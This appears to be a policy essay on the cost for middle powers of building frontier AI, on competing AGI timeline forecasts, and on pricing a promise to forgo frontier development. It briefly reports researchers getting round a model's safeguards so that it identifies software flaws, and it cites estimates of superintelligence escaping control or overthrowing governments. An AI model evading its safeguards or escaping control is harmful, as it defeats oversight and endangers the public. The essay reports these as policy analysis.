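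The evidence that followers gain from a leader's progress is also weaker than one would conclude from the 81% figure. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers' successive models improved most in the capabilities where they had been weakest. But after controlling for how good the developer's previous model was, a stronger rival did not predict a bigger improvement (estimated effect −0.078, standard error 0.116). If rivals' advances spilled over quickly, the estimate should have been clearly positive. This result weakens the case for a high diffusion rate but does not settle it, because the analysis removes progress that all developers share in a given quarter and so would miss an idea that spread to everyone at once.

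Middle powers may also copy more slowly than China does. At Gan's diffusion rate, even a follower that does no research of its own should settle at most 7.5 months behind. France's Mistral was about eight months behind in May 2025, though the data are uncertain, and most middle powers have no model that close. A state that stays two years behind must be closing less than about 4% of the gap each month, under a third of Gan's rate. Copying a training method takes people with nearly the skill to invent it. Gan's model treats research and copying as separate, but a state probably needs to do research to be able to copy, so a national research team may be valuable for helping the state copy as well as for its own discoveries.

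How much a constant lag hurts depends on what the state wants AI for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer that keeps spending the same amount on training with one whose spending grows exponentially, where both benefit from better chips and methods. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of short coding tasks an AI gets right, the developer with the fixed budget eventually catches up, since neither can score above 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, such as how long a task the AI can finish, the gap usually persists or grows. It closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

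A health ministry that wants reliable transcription can use AI that lags behind the frontier, but a defence ministry worried about a neighbour's cyberattacks probably can't, because it needs to be better than the other side. The same lag could therefore harm one government much more than another, even if they had identical programmes.

### Catching up during a pause

Gan's main finding is that the longer two rivals' agreed pause lasts, the less time the leader would have to notice and respond if the follower secretly resumed work. The gap between them stays the same during the pause, but both keep installing chips, which they may use to serve customers or do safety research. A follower that resumed later would therefore start from the same place with more computing power. In the calibration, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it broke the pause on the first day, 8.6 months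 if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two.

A state outside the agreement never stopped its research and has no need to hide it. If it already resembled Gan's follower, it would draw level in about a year. A state that has not started would take longer. The constant-speed formula gives a rough estimate if the state's research speed doubles every year, as Gan assumes for the follower. A state with a tenth of the original follower's research, facing the same gap, would need 28 months if it began on the first day of the pause, 23 months if it began a year later and 18 months if it began after two years. These figures assume that its computing power keeps growing. An agreement that denied chips to outsiders, as the MIRI draft would, could stop most of that growth.

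A pause therefore reverses the usual argument about states far from the frontier. A small programme has almost no chance of reaching a moving frontier, so the right to try is worth little. Once the frontier stops, the same programme will get there eventually, and the right gains value every year the pause lasts. The states that an agreement could have recruited most cheaply before the pause would then have the most to sell. Members would also need them most, which is Finke's worry about the outsider who buys enough chips for one training run.

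### What a frontier project would cost

To catch up with a moving frontier, a state has to raise its own research to about the leader's speed (in Gan's terms, bring *a* up to *v*). If a state two years behind could do that overnight, and could copy at the rate in the example, it would be about five months behind after a year and one month behind after two. Speeding up that quickly would be hard, because research at the leader's speed requires something like the leader's computing power and staff.

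The most detailed public estimate of what catching up would take is in *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote it just after the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable in June.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, in data centres | 275–300 |
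| Payments to limit public opposition, such as electricity subsidies and money for host regions | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they forfeit at American companies | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers for the early work | 25 |
| Energy, grid improvements and power generation | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says the chip and data centre numbers might be "off by a lot" but are probably of the right order of magnitude. Some of the estimates look low. For example, the $13 billion for energy includes only about $3 billion for running costs, but a site drawing 5.5 gigawatts would spend nearly $3 billion on electricity in a single year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Correcting this would hardly change the total, more than half of which is for chips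 and data centres.

The estimate is far higher than the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading AI cluster in 2028, mainly because a frontier developer needs much more than one cluster. Leicht notes that the few million dollars reported for training Chinese models covers only the final run. A developer also has to pay for earlier experiments, later training, and running its own AI agents, which now do much of the research. He assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab has planned. It would serve fewer customers, but he expects it to use more computing power for research.

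Several of his other assumptions are harder to satisfy than the budget:

- **A coalition pays.** Leicht thinks no single government could fund the project or withstand American pressure. Split evenly over four years, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, or about 4% of France's annual output. His likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on Washington for security.
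- **The United States keeps selling chips.** Three million is more than forty times the number that Washington authorised for the two main Gulf companies together in November 2025. Leicht's answer is for the coalition to threaten to withhold things that American chipmakers need, above all the lithography machines from ASML.
- **Experienced people move.** He budgets for about seven founders, 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, and 3,000 other staff, most of them from frontier labs. They would bring their former employers' methods with them. He expects this channel to narrow as labs divide up their secrets internally.
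- **The current approach to AI wins.** The project would copy what American labs do and would not bet on a new method.

The case for spending the money also requires that the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and that American supply can't be trusted. The June shutdown made the second premise more plausible. Gartner, a technology research firm, called it the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using and warned that it probably wouldn't be the last, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Leicht does not expect the project to happen. He offers the essay both as a plan and to show how unrealistic most talk of "sovereign AI" is, and he would still rather see allies trade data centres and industrial strengths for access to American models.

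He also rejects the obvious way to save money, aiming for a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if the United States restricts its best models, a follower can no longer see what it is following, and second place is little use anyway. If the United States doesn't restrict them, importing is cheaper. This leaves out many cases in between. In December, six months after the shutdown, Chinese followers were only about three months behind on general tests, so they could still see the frontier. And a model several months behind is useful insurance against a supplier who cuts off everything.

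Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer, American coding agents would be further ahead, and Washington would be more alert. By the time governments had agreed to $600 billion, he said, the project would need something like $1 trillion. These figures are guesses made in conversation, but if the cost did rise by a fifth every six months, it would double in just under two years. The option to develop frontier AI would then lose value both because less time remained to use it and because using it would cost more.

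### How long the building takes

Leicht expects a first, rudimentary model within months of the first clusters coming online, and a frontier model perhaps two years after the project's launch, if things go well. That schedule is tight, since he estimated in the interview that a big data centre would realistically take 18 to 24 months to build. He was discussing a different plan, in which countries host data centres for American labs in return for access, but the buildings would be much the same.

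Other figures are similar or longer. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Buying tens of thousands of chips adds about half a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, although a developer can order them during construction. Electricity may take longest. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that building a data centre's shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, while the average wait for power is four years.

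The project would need five or six gigawatts, so it would have to build at several sites at once. Leicht suggests places that already have spare power, such as the French nuclear grid, Scandinavia and former industrial zones in Germany, and points out that Germany built liquefied natural gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. The $25 billion for rented chips and borrowed supercomputers is meant to let researchers start before any of the sites are ready.

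The two-year estimate therefore assumes that the money is already approved, the researchers come quickly, and the first sites don't have to wait for electricity. Approval alone might take six months even if every treasury were willing, and an average American wait for power would double the estimate. Three to five years from a political decision seems more likely, even for a rich coalition. A programme run by France or South Korea alone could reach the frontier in two years only if nearly everything went right and someone else helped to pay.

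### Getting access without building

The Substack writer guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, worries that Leicht's cost estimate will persuade governments to do nothing. guywj proposes that middle powers form the same coalition but first use it to bargain for access to American models. Each has something the AI industry needs: the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes high-bandwidth memory, Japan makes semiconductor equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. guywj concedes that ASML alone has brought Europe little leverage, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance and trade, but suggests that a group might do better.

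The United States could split such a coalition by offering its members separate deals, but it could do the same to Leicht's coalition. Finding out that the members can be split would be much cheaper during bargaining than after spending $500 billion. If the bargaining failed for some other reason, the coalition could still build its own model, but on Leicht's guess about rising prices, a year of failed bargaining would add over $200 billion to the cost. The coalition would also have used up some of the threats it needed to protect its chip supply.

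Leicht had already considered a different shortcut in March 2026, when the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and some Europeans hoped the company might move to Europe. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (Leicht, 2026) argues that it could not, because a frontier lab depends on its computing power and its investors, and Europe could not replace either. Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one project, while all of Europe's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI accelerators. Washington could also bar a departing lab from using American data centres. Anthropic has since gone public, which ties it more closely to American investors.

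He proposes attracting part of a lab's business in steps. Allied governments could offer long contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, lighter copyright rules for training, quick permits for power plants and lower corporate taxes. A country that hosted a sizeable share of a lab's computing power could switch it off if the lab broke a promise of access, and might also collect some tax. This would be far cheaper than the Moonshot, since the companies would pay for most of the construction. But the host would still have no frontier programme of its own, so it would have little to lose by promising not to start one.

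### Whether latecomers get another chance

Leicht's price rises on the assumption that entry gets harder every year. Economists who study how poorer countries catch up have often been more hopeful. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that latecomers have advantages because they can borrow technology that others paid to develop and go straight to the newest and largest plants. Latecomers need institutions that can raise a lot of money at once. Large banks did this in nineteenth-century Germany, and the state did it in Russia. The Moonshot is close to the Russian case, with treasuries paying for what private investors won't.

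Borrowing technology helps latecomers follow, but Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in *Catching Up in Technology* (1988) that their chance to get ahead comes when one technology replaces another. Early on, much of the knowledge is still in universities, plants are small, and established companies lack long experience with the new technology. Entry costs rise as the technology develops and companies accumulate know-how they don't share. Entry becomes easier again once the technology is mature and the know-how has spread, but by then there is less to gain. Keun Lee and Franco Malerba, in *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership* (2017), added that shifts in demand and government policy also create opportunities. Only latecomers able to respond benefit, and leaders often help them by clinging to what made them successful. Nokia overtook Motorola when mobile phones went digital,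 then fell behind when smartphones arrived.

By this account, frontier AI is now in the expensive middle stage, when entry is hardest. Leicht and others who argue that the window for entry is closing are right about the present, but they could be wrong about the next ten or twenty years if a new way of building AI replaces the current one and newcomers can use it.

Leicht doesn't expect a new approach to AI to let latecomers catch up. He thinks the companies looking for one are unlikely to succeed, and that if one exists, a lab with more chips and talent will probably find it first. The history of phones is also a poor guide to how AI labs would respond, because Nokia's factories, suppliers and software were built around its old product, whereas a lab could probably run a new kind of model on much of the hardware it already owns.

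But AI leaders also have an unusual weakness, which is that their chips become outdated within a few years and they must keep buying new ones. A state that entered in 2032 would need roughly the same new chips as everyone else, so it would lose little by not having bought any in 2026. It would, however, lack experienced staff, revenue, and the AI agents that leading labs use for their own research. Leicht considers the agents a growing advantage because each generation helps build the next and the labs don't have to share them.

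DeepSeek's R1 provides a small test of how fast a follower can exploit a new method. Four months after OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, R1 scored higher on Epoch's index. DeepSeek could do this because it had been training large models for some time. A country that had only fine-tuned other people's models would probably have missed this opportunity, which fits Lee and Malerba's point about being able to respond to such opportunities.

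Past catch-ups took much longer than four months. Samsung started making memory chips for computers in 1983 and led the world market by about 1992. Airbus, which Leicht cites as a model for public ownership, was founded in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. If AGI is three years away, a latecomer doesn't have time to catch up at that pace. AI might also speed up the discovery of new methods, but the labs with the best AI would find most of them and could keep them secret. The closing-window view is therefore hard to fault on short timelines.

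Long timelines may give latecomers new chances to catch up, depending on why AGI is taking so long. The best case for them is that progress stalls because the current approach has reached its limits. Know-how will then spread, the cost of matching the leaders will fall, and AGI may eventually come from an entirely new approach. If progress is steady but AGI is still far off, the leaders' spending will keep rising and latecomers may be unable to catch up for decades. If governments have agreed to a pause, catching up gets easier with every year that outsiders can still buy chips.

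A promise that covered only frontier models would leave a middle power free to pursue robotics and industrial AI, where Brookings finds American suppliers less dominant. But a permanent promise would also cover any frontier method invented in 2035. For a state far behind the frontier that expects AGI to take decades, the chance to use such later methods may be most of what it gives up by signing.

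## Choosing whose AGI timeline to use

A state's own AGI timeline sets the lowest payment it will accept to forgo frontier AI, because it will sign only if it expects to be no worse off. The buyer's timeline determines only the most that the buyer, probably the United States or a group of states that includes it, will pay. Similarly, an oil company that wants a farmer to sign away the drilling rights to a field, to keep rivals out, will offer little if its geologists think the field is dry. But a farmer who suspects there is oil won't accept a token payment, however good the geologists are.

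An analyst who uses one AGI forecast for both the payer and the state being paid will misjudge the price whenever the two disagree about timelines. They could disagree widely, because respectable forecasts published in 2026 differ by more than 20 years.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project has one of the shortest timelines. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028.

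Their main reason was an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had implied a less than 4% chance of reaching that speedup by November.

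Their earlier updates show how sudden the change was. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automating a lab's software engineering, an easier milestone, was mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view just as quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he describes going within three months from expecting superintelligence in "the better part of a decade" or later to expecting it by 2030.

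Two founders of Google DeepMind give similar dates. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, now expects AGI in two to three years, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in October. He had called AGI very likely within five years in April and put it three to five years away in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65%, Digg reported in November.

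Panels of experts expect a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 2047.

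Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is about a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI research without needing more chips. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In a 2025 conversation with Barnett, then a colleague at Epoch AI, Erdil said that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away. Erdil argued that AI was improving fast at mathematics and programming, but much more slowly at planning, adapting to changed circumstances and common sense, which matter in nearly every job. Erdil's estimate has since moved about 15 years earlier, if the two milestones are comparable.

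Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) expected AI to do very well on existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. On this view, even if AI can do a job in principle, businesses can't rely on it until it stops making rare but costly mistakes.

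Recent evidence favours the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and such effects are closer to what Erdil and Kapoor have in mind.

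### How definitions move the dates

| Forecaster | What the AI must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Be good enough at research that a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
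| Legg, November 2026 | Do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Automate all work | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

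Forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to be on sale, affordable and competent in every desk job, so a lab could have a highly capable research system for years before it met that definition. Economic milestones may come even later. In the 2025 conversation, Erdil put AI that could do any remote job about 30 years away, and several consecutive years of growth above 5% about 35 years away. At the other extreme, the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will be able to judge that prediction a year from now.

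Different definitions don't explain the whole gap, though. Beating the best experts at virtually everything is harder than beating nine in ten professionals, yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone up to a 65% chance before 2028, while the expert panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of the easier one by 2039. (This is a rough figure, found by multiplying the panel's median 80% chance that AGI arrives this century by its median 25% chance that, if so, it comes by 2039.) Hassabis also sets a demanding test, asking whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered six months before Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast and 2026 has been an unusual year, but much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

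The most relevant milestone for deciding how much to pay a state to forgo frontier AI is the point after which it could no longer catch up. If Kokotajlo is right about the feedback loop, that point is the automation of AI research, which could come well before AI does most office work. If Erdil is right, a leader whose AI does its research would still need more chips, data and experience to pull far ahead, and followers might have another decade. Two governments could therefore agree on when AI will replace researchers and still disagree on how long followers will be able to catch up.

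### What governments seem to believe

Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* (2025) that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing. The essay appeared soon after the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The rule put India in the second tier and split EU members between tiers, which endangered joint European computing projects, but Leicht says top politicians in these countries hardly reacted. The main exception is the UAE, which recognised that it had the money and energy the AI industry needed and negotiated better terms. Leicht also calls the UK "uniquely aware" of what AI progress means.

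This slightly overstates the silence, since two European commissioners publicly objected to the rule in January 2025. The European Commission also doesn't seem to expect slow progress. President Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission wrote that the next generation of frontier models could bring a leap towards AGI.

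*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements but still concludes that Europe has limited strategic awareness of frontier AI and that EU strategies do not match the pace of global competition. Its plausible window for AGI is 2030 to 2040, or possibly earlier, so von der Leyen publicly expected faster progress than the report did. Leicht's claim therefore fits the Commission's actions better than its public statements.

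Evidence of Britain's timeline comes more from its preparations than from stated dates. The Government Office for Science published scenarios for 2030 that range from disappointing AI to a system so capable that nobody can evaluate all its uses. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for at least twenty times more public computing power for research by 2030. In 2023 the government set up the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It would have had little reason to do so if it thought advanced AI was decades off.

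A French government commission recommended in 2024 that France spend €5 billion a year on AI for five years. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment. Neither figure implies a particular AGI date, because data centres could pay off whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The UAE adopted its national strategy, which aims for leadership in AI by 2031, before ChatGPT existed. Abu Dhabi has since announced plans to use AI throughout its government by 2027, but that requires good AI tools, not AGI.

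Most of these documents predate the progress of 2026, and governments may have since changed their views as abruptly as Patel did. Leicht doubted that any wake-up call would come. The closest thing to one was probably the shutdown of Fable in June 2026, but governments mainly learned from it that American supply is unreliable. A government could therefore want its own models without having changed its mind about AGI.

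### When the buyer and the state disagree

The mismatch is easiest to see with a state far from the frontier. Suppose Vietnam would need 12 years to get there, finishing around the end of 2038 if it began now. A buyer who agrees with Lifland and colleagues would think AGI almost certain to arrive first, so Vietnam would be giving up almost nothing by promising not to build. If Vietnam's government agreed with the expert panel instead, it would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Vietnam might still fail to reach the frontier for lack of money or chips, but probably not for lack of time. Its government would therefore think it was giving up an opportunity that would last for decades.

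The disagreement would also affect how Vietnam valued the payment. A buyer would probably offer access to advanced AI, which a state that underestimates AI will undervalue. Vietnam would then ask a lot for its right to develop frontier AI and give the buyer little credit for the access. Leicht compares such negotiations to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when buyers would have paid far less than the shares turned out to be worth.

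The buyer would also have little reason to make up the difference. If it thinks Vietnam can't reach the frontier before AGI, it won't see Vietnam's programme as a threat. Two sides with very different timelines may fail to agree even though each is reasoning sensibly from its own timeline.

A buyer who wants to halt frontier AI everywhere has a better reason to pay, but can't as easily argue that short timelines make a state's right to develop frontier AI worth little. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown. If the United States and China stopped, AGI would probably arrive later than forecast, and Vietnam would have more time to use its right. An American negotiator can't consistently say that Vietnam's right is worthless because AGI is due in 2027 while proposing a treaty to prevent that. The argument works only if the treaty would collapse without Vietnam, because refusing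 would then leave AGI on its original schedule, but a single far state is unlikely to be that important.

The state has to consider two timelines, one in which it signs and one in which it doesn't. Even a government that accepts the AI Futures forecast should use the second to price its promise, and that timeline may be quite long if the leaders intend to pause anyway.

A near-frontier state may instead expect AGI sooner than the buyer does. Suppose the buyer expects AGI around 2050 and France expects it in 2033. France might need two to seven years to reach the frontier, so it would think it could still get there in time if it started soon. The buyer would see little urgency and offer a modest sum for what it considered an ordinary industrial concession, while France would think it was giving up its place in the most important technology of the century.

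A buyer with a short timeline could also undervalue France's promise. If AGI comes before 2028, France is effectively a far state, because even in its best case it reaches the frontier only in late 2028. If the French government still expects AGI in the early 2030s, it will ask for a price that the buyer thinks absurd.

### What happens if a state changes its mind

Persuading a state that expects AGI to be far off that it is near should lower the price the state would accept to give up its right to develop frontier AI, and make it value access to other countries' AI more. The second effect helps a buyer who can supply that access. Leicht similarly argues that the United States should want its allies to understand AI better, because nearly any plan they adopt will involve importing something American.

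The effect of a shorter timeline on a near-frontier state's price depends on how close the new date is. If France moved its median AGI forecast from 2050 to 2033, its price would probably rise, because a programme would have time to finish but not much to spare. If it moved from 2033 to 2028, its price would probably fall, because the programme would probably not finish in time. The same evidence could therefore make Vietnam cheaper to recruit and France more expensive. A buyer can hardly give the two governments different timelines, since they read the same forecasts and talk to each other.

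Persuasion may also change how a government sees the danger. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government within a year if nobody slows down. A government that believed this might want a halt for its own safety and ask for much less money to join one, as long as it thought joining made the halt more likely. If it doubted that the Americans or Chinese would stop, the same belief could make it want an AI of its own.

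Claims about AGI timelines matter only if the state believes them. Leicht reports that visits from the heads of AI companies have made many European policymakers more sceptical, because they suspect the claims serve business interests. A buyer has the same problem, since it gains if a far state believes its right is about to expire. The buyer would be more convincing if it restricted its own companies first, or if the state's own scientists tested the models and then gave the warning.

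### Working out what a state really expects

A government's statements about AGI may be a bargaining position. A far state that wants a high price has reason to insist that AGI is decades away. A near-frontier state can gain by claiming that it is about to start a programme that would finish just before AGI arrives. Governments also speak to audiences at home. Von der Leyen was addressing a budget conference, where the speed of AI is an argument for a flexible budget.

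Spending is harder to fake, but it can also mislead. In July 2026, the year von der Leyen had expected AI to approach human reasoning, the Commission was still inviting bids for its AI gigafactories. If it had fully believed that date, it would probably have tried to have the sites running by then. But the delay might reflect slow procurement or disagreement among member states, and a state can spend heavily on data centres just to attract jobs. Leicht advises judging middle powers by what they do, and warns that setting up an AI strategy unit may show some awareness but no willingness to make difficult trade-offs.

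Plans made for other purposes are often more revealing, because officials are less likely to write them with a negotiation in mind. A finance ministry's long-term projections of tax revenue and pensions contain assumptions about employment in the 2040s. If they assume that people will still do most office work, the ministry isn't planning for AGI by 2030, whatever the president has said. Defence plans also look decades ahead, because they include equipment that will be in service that long. The EU's next long-term budget will run from 2028 to 2034, which covers most of the dates in the shorter forecasts. Its rules for moving money quickly would therefore be some evidence of how seriously the EU takes those forecasts. These plans can lag behind ministers' private views, since a ministry may take years to change its standard assumptions.

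The negotiation will provide some evidence of a state's own timeline. A state that expects AGI within a few years will bargain hardest over the start of the agreement, including when chips arrive and whether it can finish projects already under way. One that expects AGI around 2050 will care more about how long the promise lasts and how easily it can leave, and may accept very little in return for a five-year promise. That could suit a buyer who thinks the next five years will be decisive.

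## Calculating the price of restraint under short and long timelines

A state's build time and its AGI timeline together give the odds that a programme started today would finish before AGI. To turn those odds into a price, an analyst also needs to know what finishing in time would be worth, and people disagree about that even more than about when AGI will arrive.

### What reaching the frontier would be worth

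The prize for reaching the frontier is how much better off a state would be with its own frontier AI when AGI arrives than if it relied on AI that somebody else controls. If foreign suppliers sold the state everything it needed at a fair price, the prize would be small, however much AI changed the world. If they cut the state off, or used its dependence to demand land or military bases, the prize might be larger than its present economy.

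Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that a middle power's strategy should depend on the speed of frontier progress and on the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast or slow progress, combined with a large or small premium, gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The labs keep their methods secret and stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to limit who may use the best systems. Middle powers would then need the best AI most and have the hardest time getting it.

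The same two variables, the timeline and the prize, determine the price of restraint. The speed of progress sets the timeline, while the premium and the supplier's reliability set the prize. Winter-Levy adds that the variables aren't fully independent, because scaling up computing power might produce both fast progress and a longer lead. A short timeline may therefore come with a large prize.

In June 2026 the US government gave its allies some evidence about both the premium and the supplier. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later an export control order cut off foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report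 by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made it identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same flaws, and many found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned for users everywhere the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had already let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again the week before. Anthropic was then still working with officials on access for its foreign partners.

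A prudent government should now think a cut-off more likely than it did in May. But the suspension is weak evidence that the premium is large, since it lasted less than three weeks and foreign users could still use Anthropic's other models. Losing access for years to a system that did most of a country's office work would cost far more.

A state can also protect itself without reaching the frontier. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* sorts the risks of importing AI by severity. A supplier may raise prices once customers can't easily leave, ration supply to use the computing power for something else, or cut a customer off altogether. Contracts with several competing suppliers deal with price rises, and data centres at home help with rationing. Leicht suggests preparing for a full cut-off with secure national infrastructure for defence work and a developer a little behind the frontier in a closely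 allied country. These precautions are much cheaper than a frontier project, so the prize should include only the protection they can't provide.

He does give reasons why that remainder might be large. Trading firms already spend enormous sums to be microseconds faster than their rivals, and he expects similarly small advantages to decide competition in many more industries. Attackers will also have near-frontier systems, stealing them if necessary, so a country defending itself with older systems would be at a disadvantage.

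#### Betting on a protector

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a bleaker form of dependence, which it calls "Vassal's Wager". It argues that middle powers can't seriously compete in a race to superintelligence, so a state may have to ally with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The bet succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of what it builds, avoids a ruinous war with its rival and keeps its word. If a state gave each of these four conditions an independent 70% chance, its chance of coming out well would be about 24%.

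A government that saw its position this way would put a high value on having its own frontier AI, but it shouldn't count all of the remaining 76% towards that value. A national programme might help if the patron lost or broke its word, but it would do little about an AI that escaped a superpower's control, or about a war between superpowers. Those dangers make the future worse with or without a national programme, and leave the difference between the two about the same or smaller. The paper recommends that middle powers instead make a binding agreement among themselves to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for Washington and Beijing to cooperate.

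#### Cheap followers

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, think that owning the best model is worth far less than the labs' investors assume. Customers can switch models by changing a setting, so competition keeps prices down and users get most of the value. Open models also limit what the leaders can charge. The Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to chipmakers and to organisations that rebuild their work around AI. Their example is a tax authority hunting for fraud, which must legally justify every adverse decision even if it has a better model.

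Others reach similar conclusions. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, say the race middle powers can win is the one to adopt frontier AI well. The Viennese research institute oiip argues in *The Great AI Game* that, "for now", every state except the United States and China can get AI good enough for its strategic needs without developing frontier models, because open models keep catching up with them within months.

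Garicano and Saa-Requejo acknowledge that a lab whose model improves itself could escape the competition they describe, and coding is one area where this might happen. Most people who expect AGI in two or three years expect it because of such self-improvement, so the case for a small prize is much stronger on long timelines than on short ones. One reader, who co-wrote a proposal for a "CERN for AI", also objected that Chinese open models were falling further behind in independent tests. The three-month gap that Raschka measured in December suggests otherwise for general tests, though followers do worse on private questions and cyber tasks.

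Garicano and Saa-Requejo still want middle powers to fund a shared open model one or two tiers behind the frontier, as insurance against rationing and lock-in. Whether a state that renounced frontier AI could take part depends on the training limit in the agreement. A limit at the current frontier would probably allow the shared model, but one as low as the MIRI draft's would ban it, and the state would also need compensation for losing that insurance.

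#### Putting a number on it

The market value of a frontier lab is a starting point, since in Leicht's plan the governments that paid for the project would own the resulting company. According to Bove, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. The Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. A new state-owned lab without Anthropic's customers would be worth less to shareholders, but it would also give its owners security, which share prices don't include. Leicht thinks a frontier model keeps its edge for about three months, so the cost of staying at the frontier has to be subtracted from the prize.

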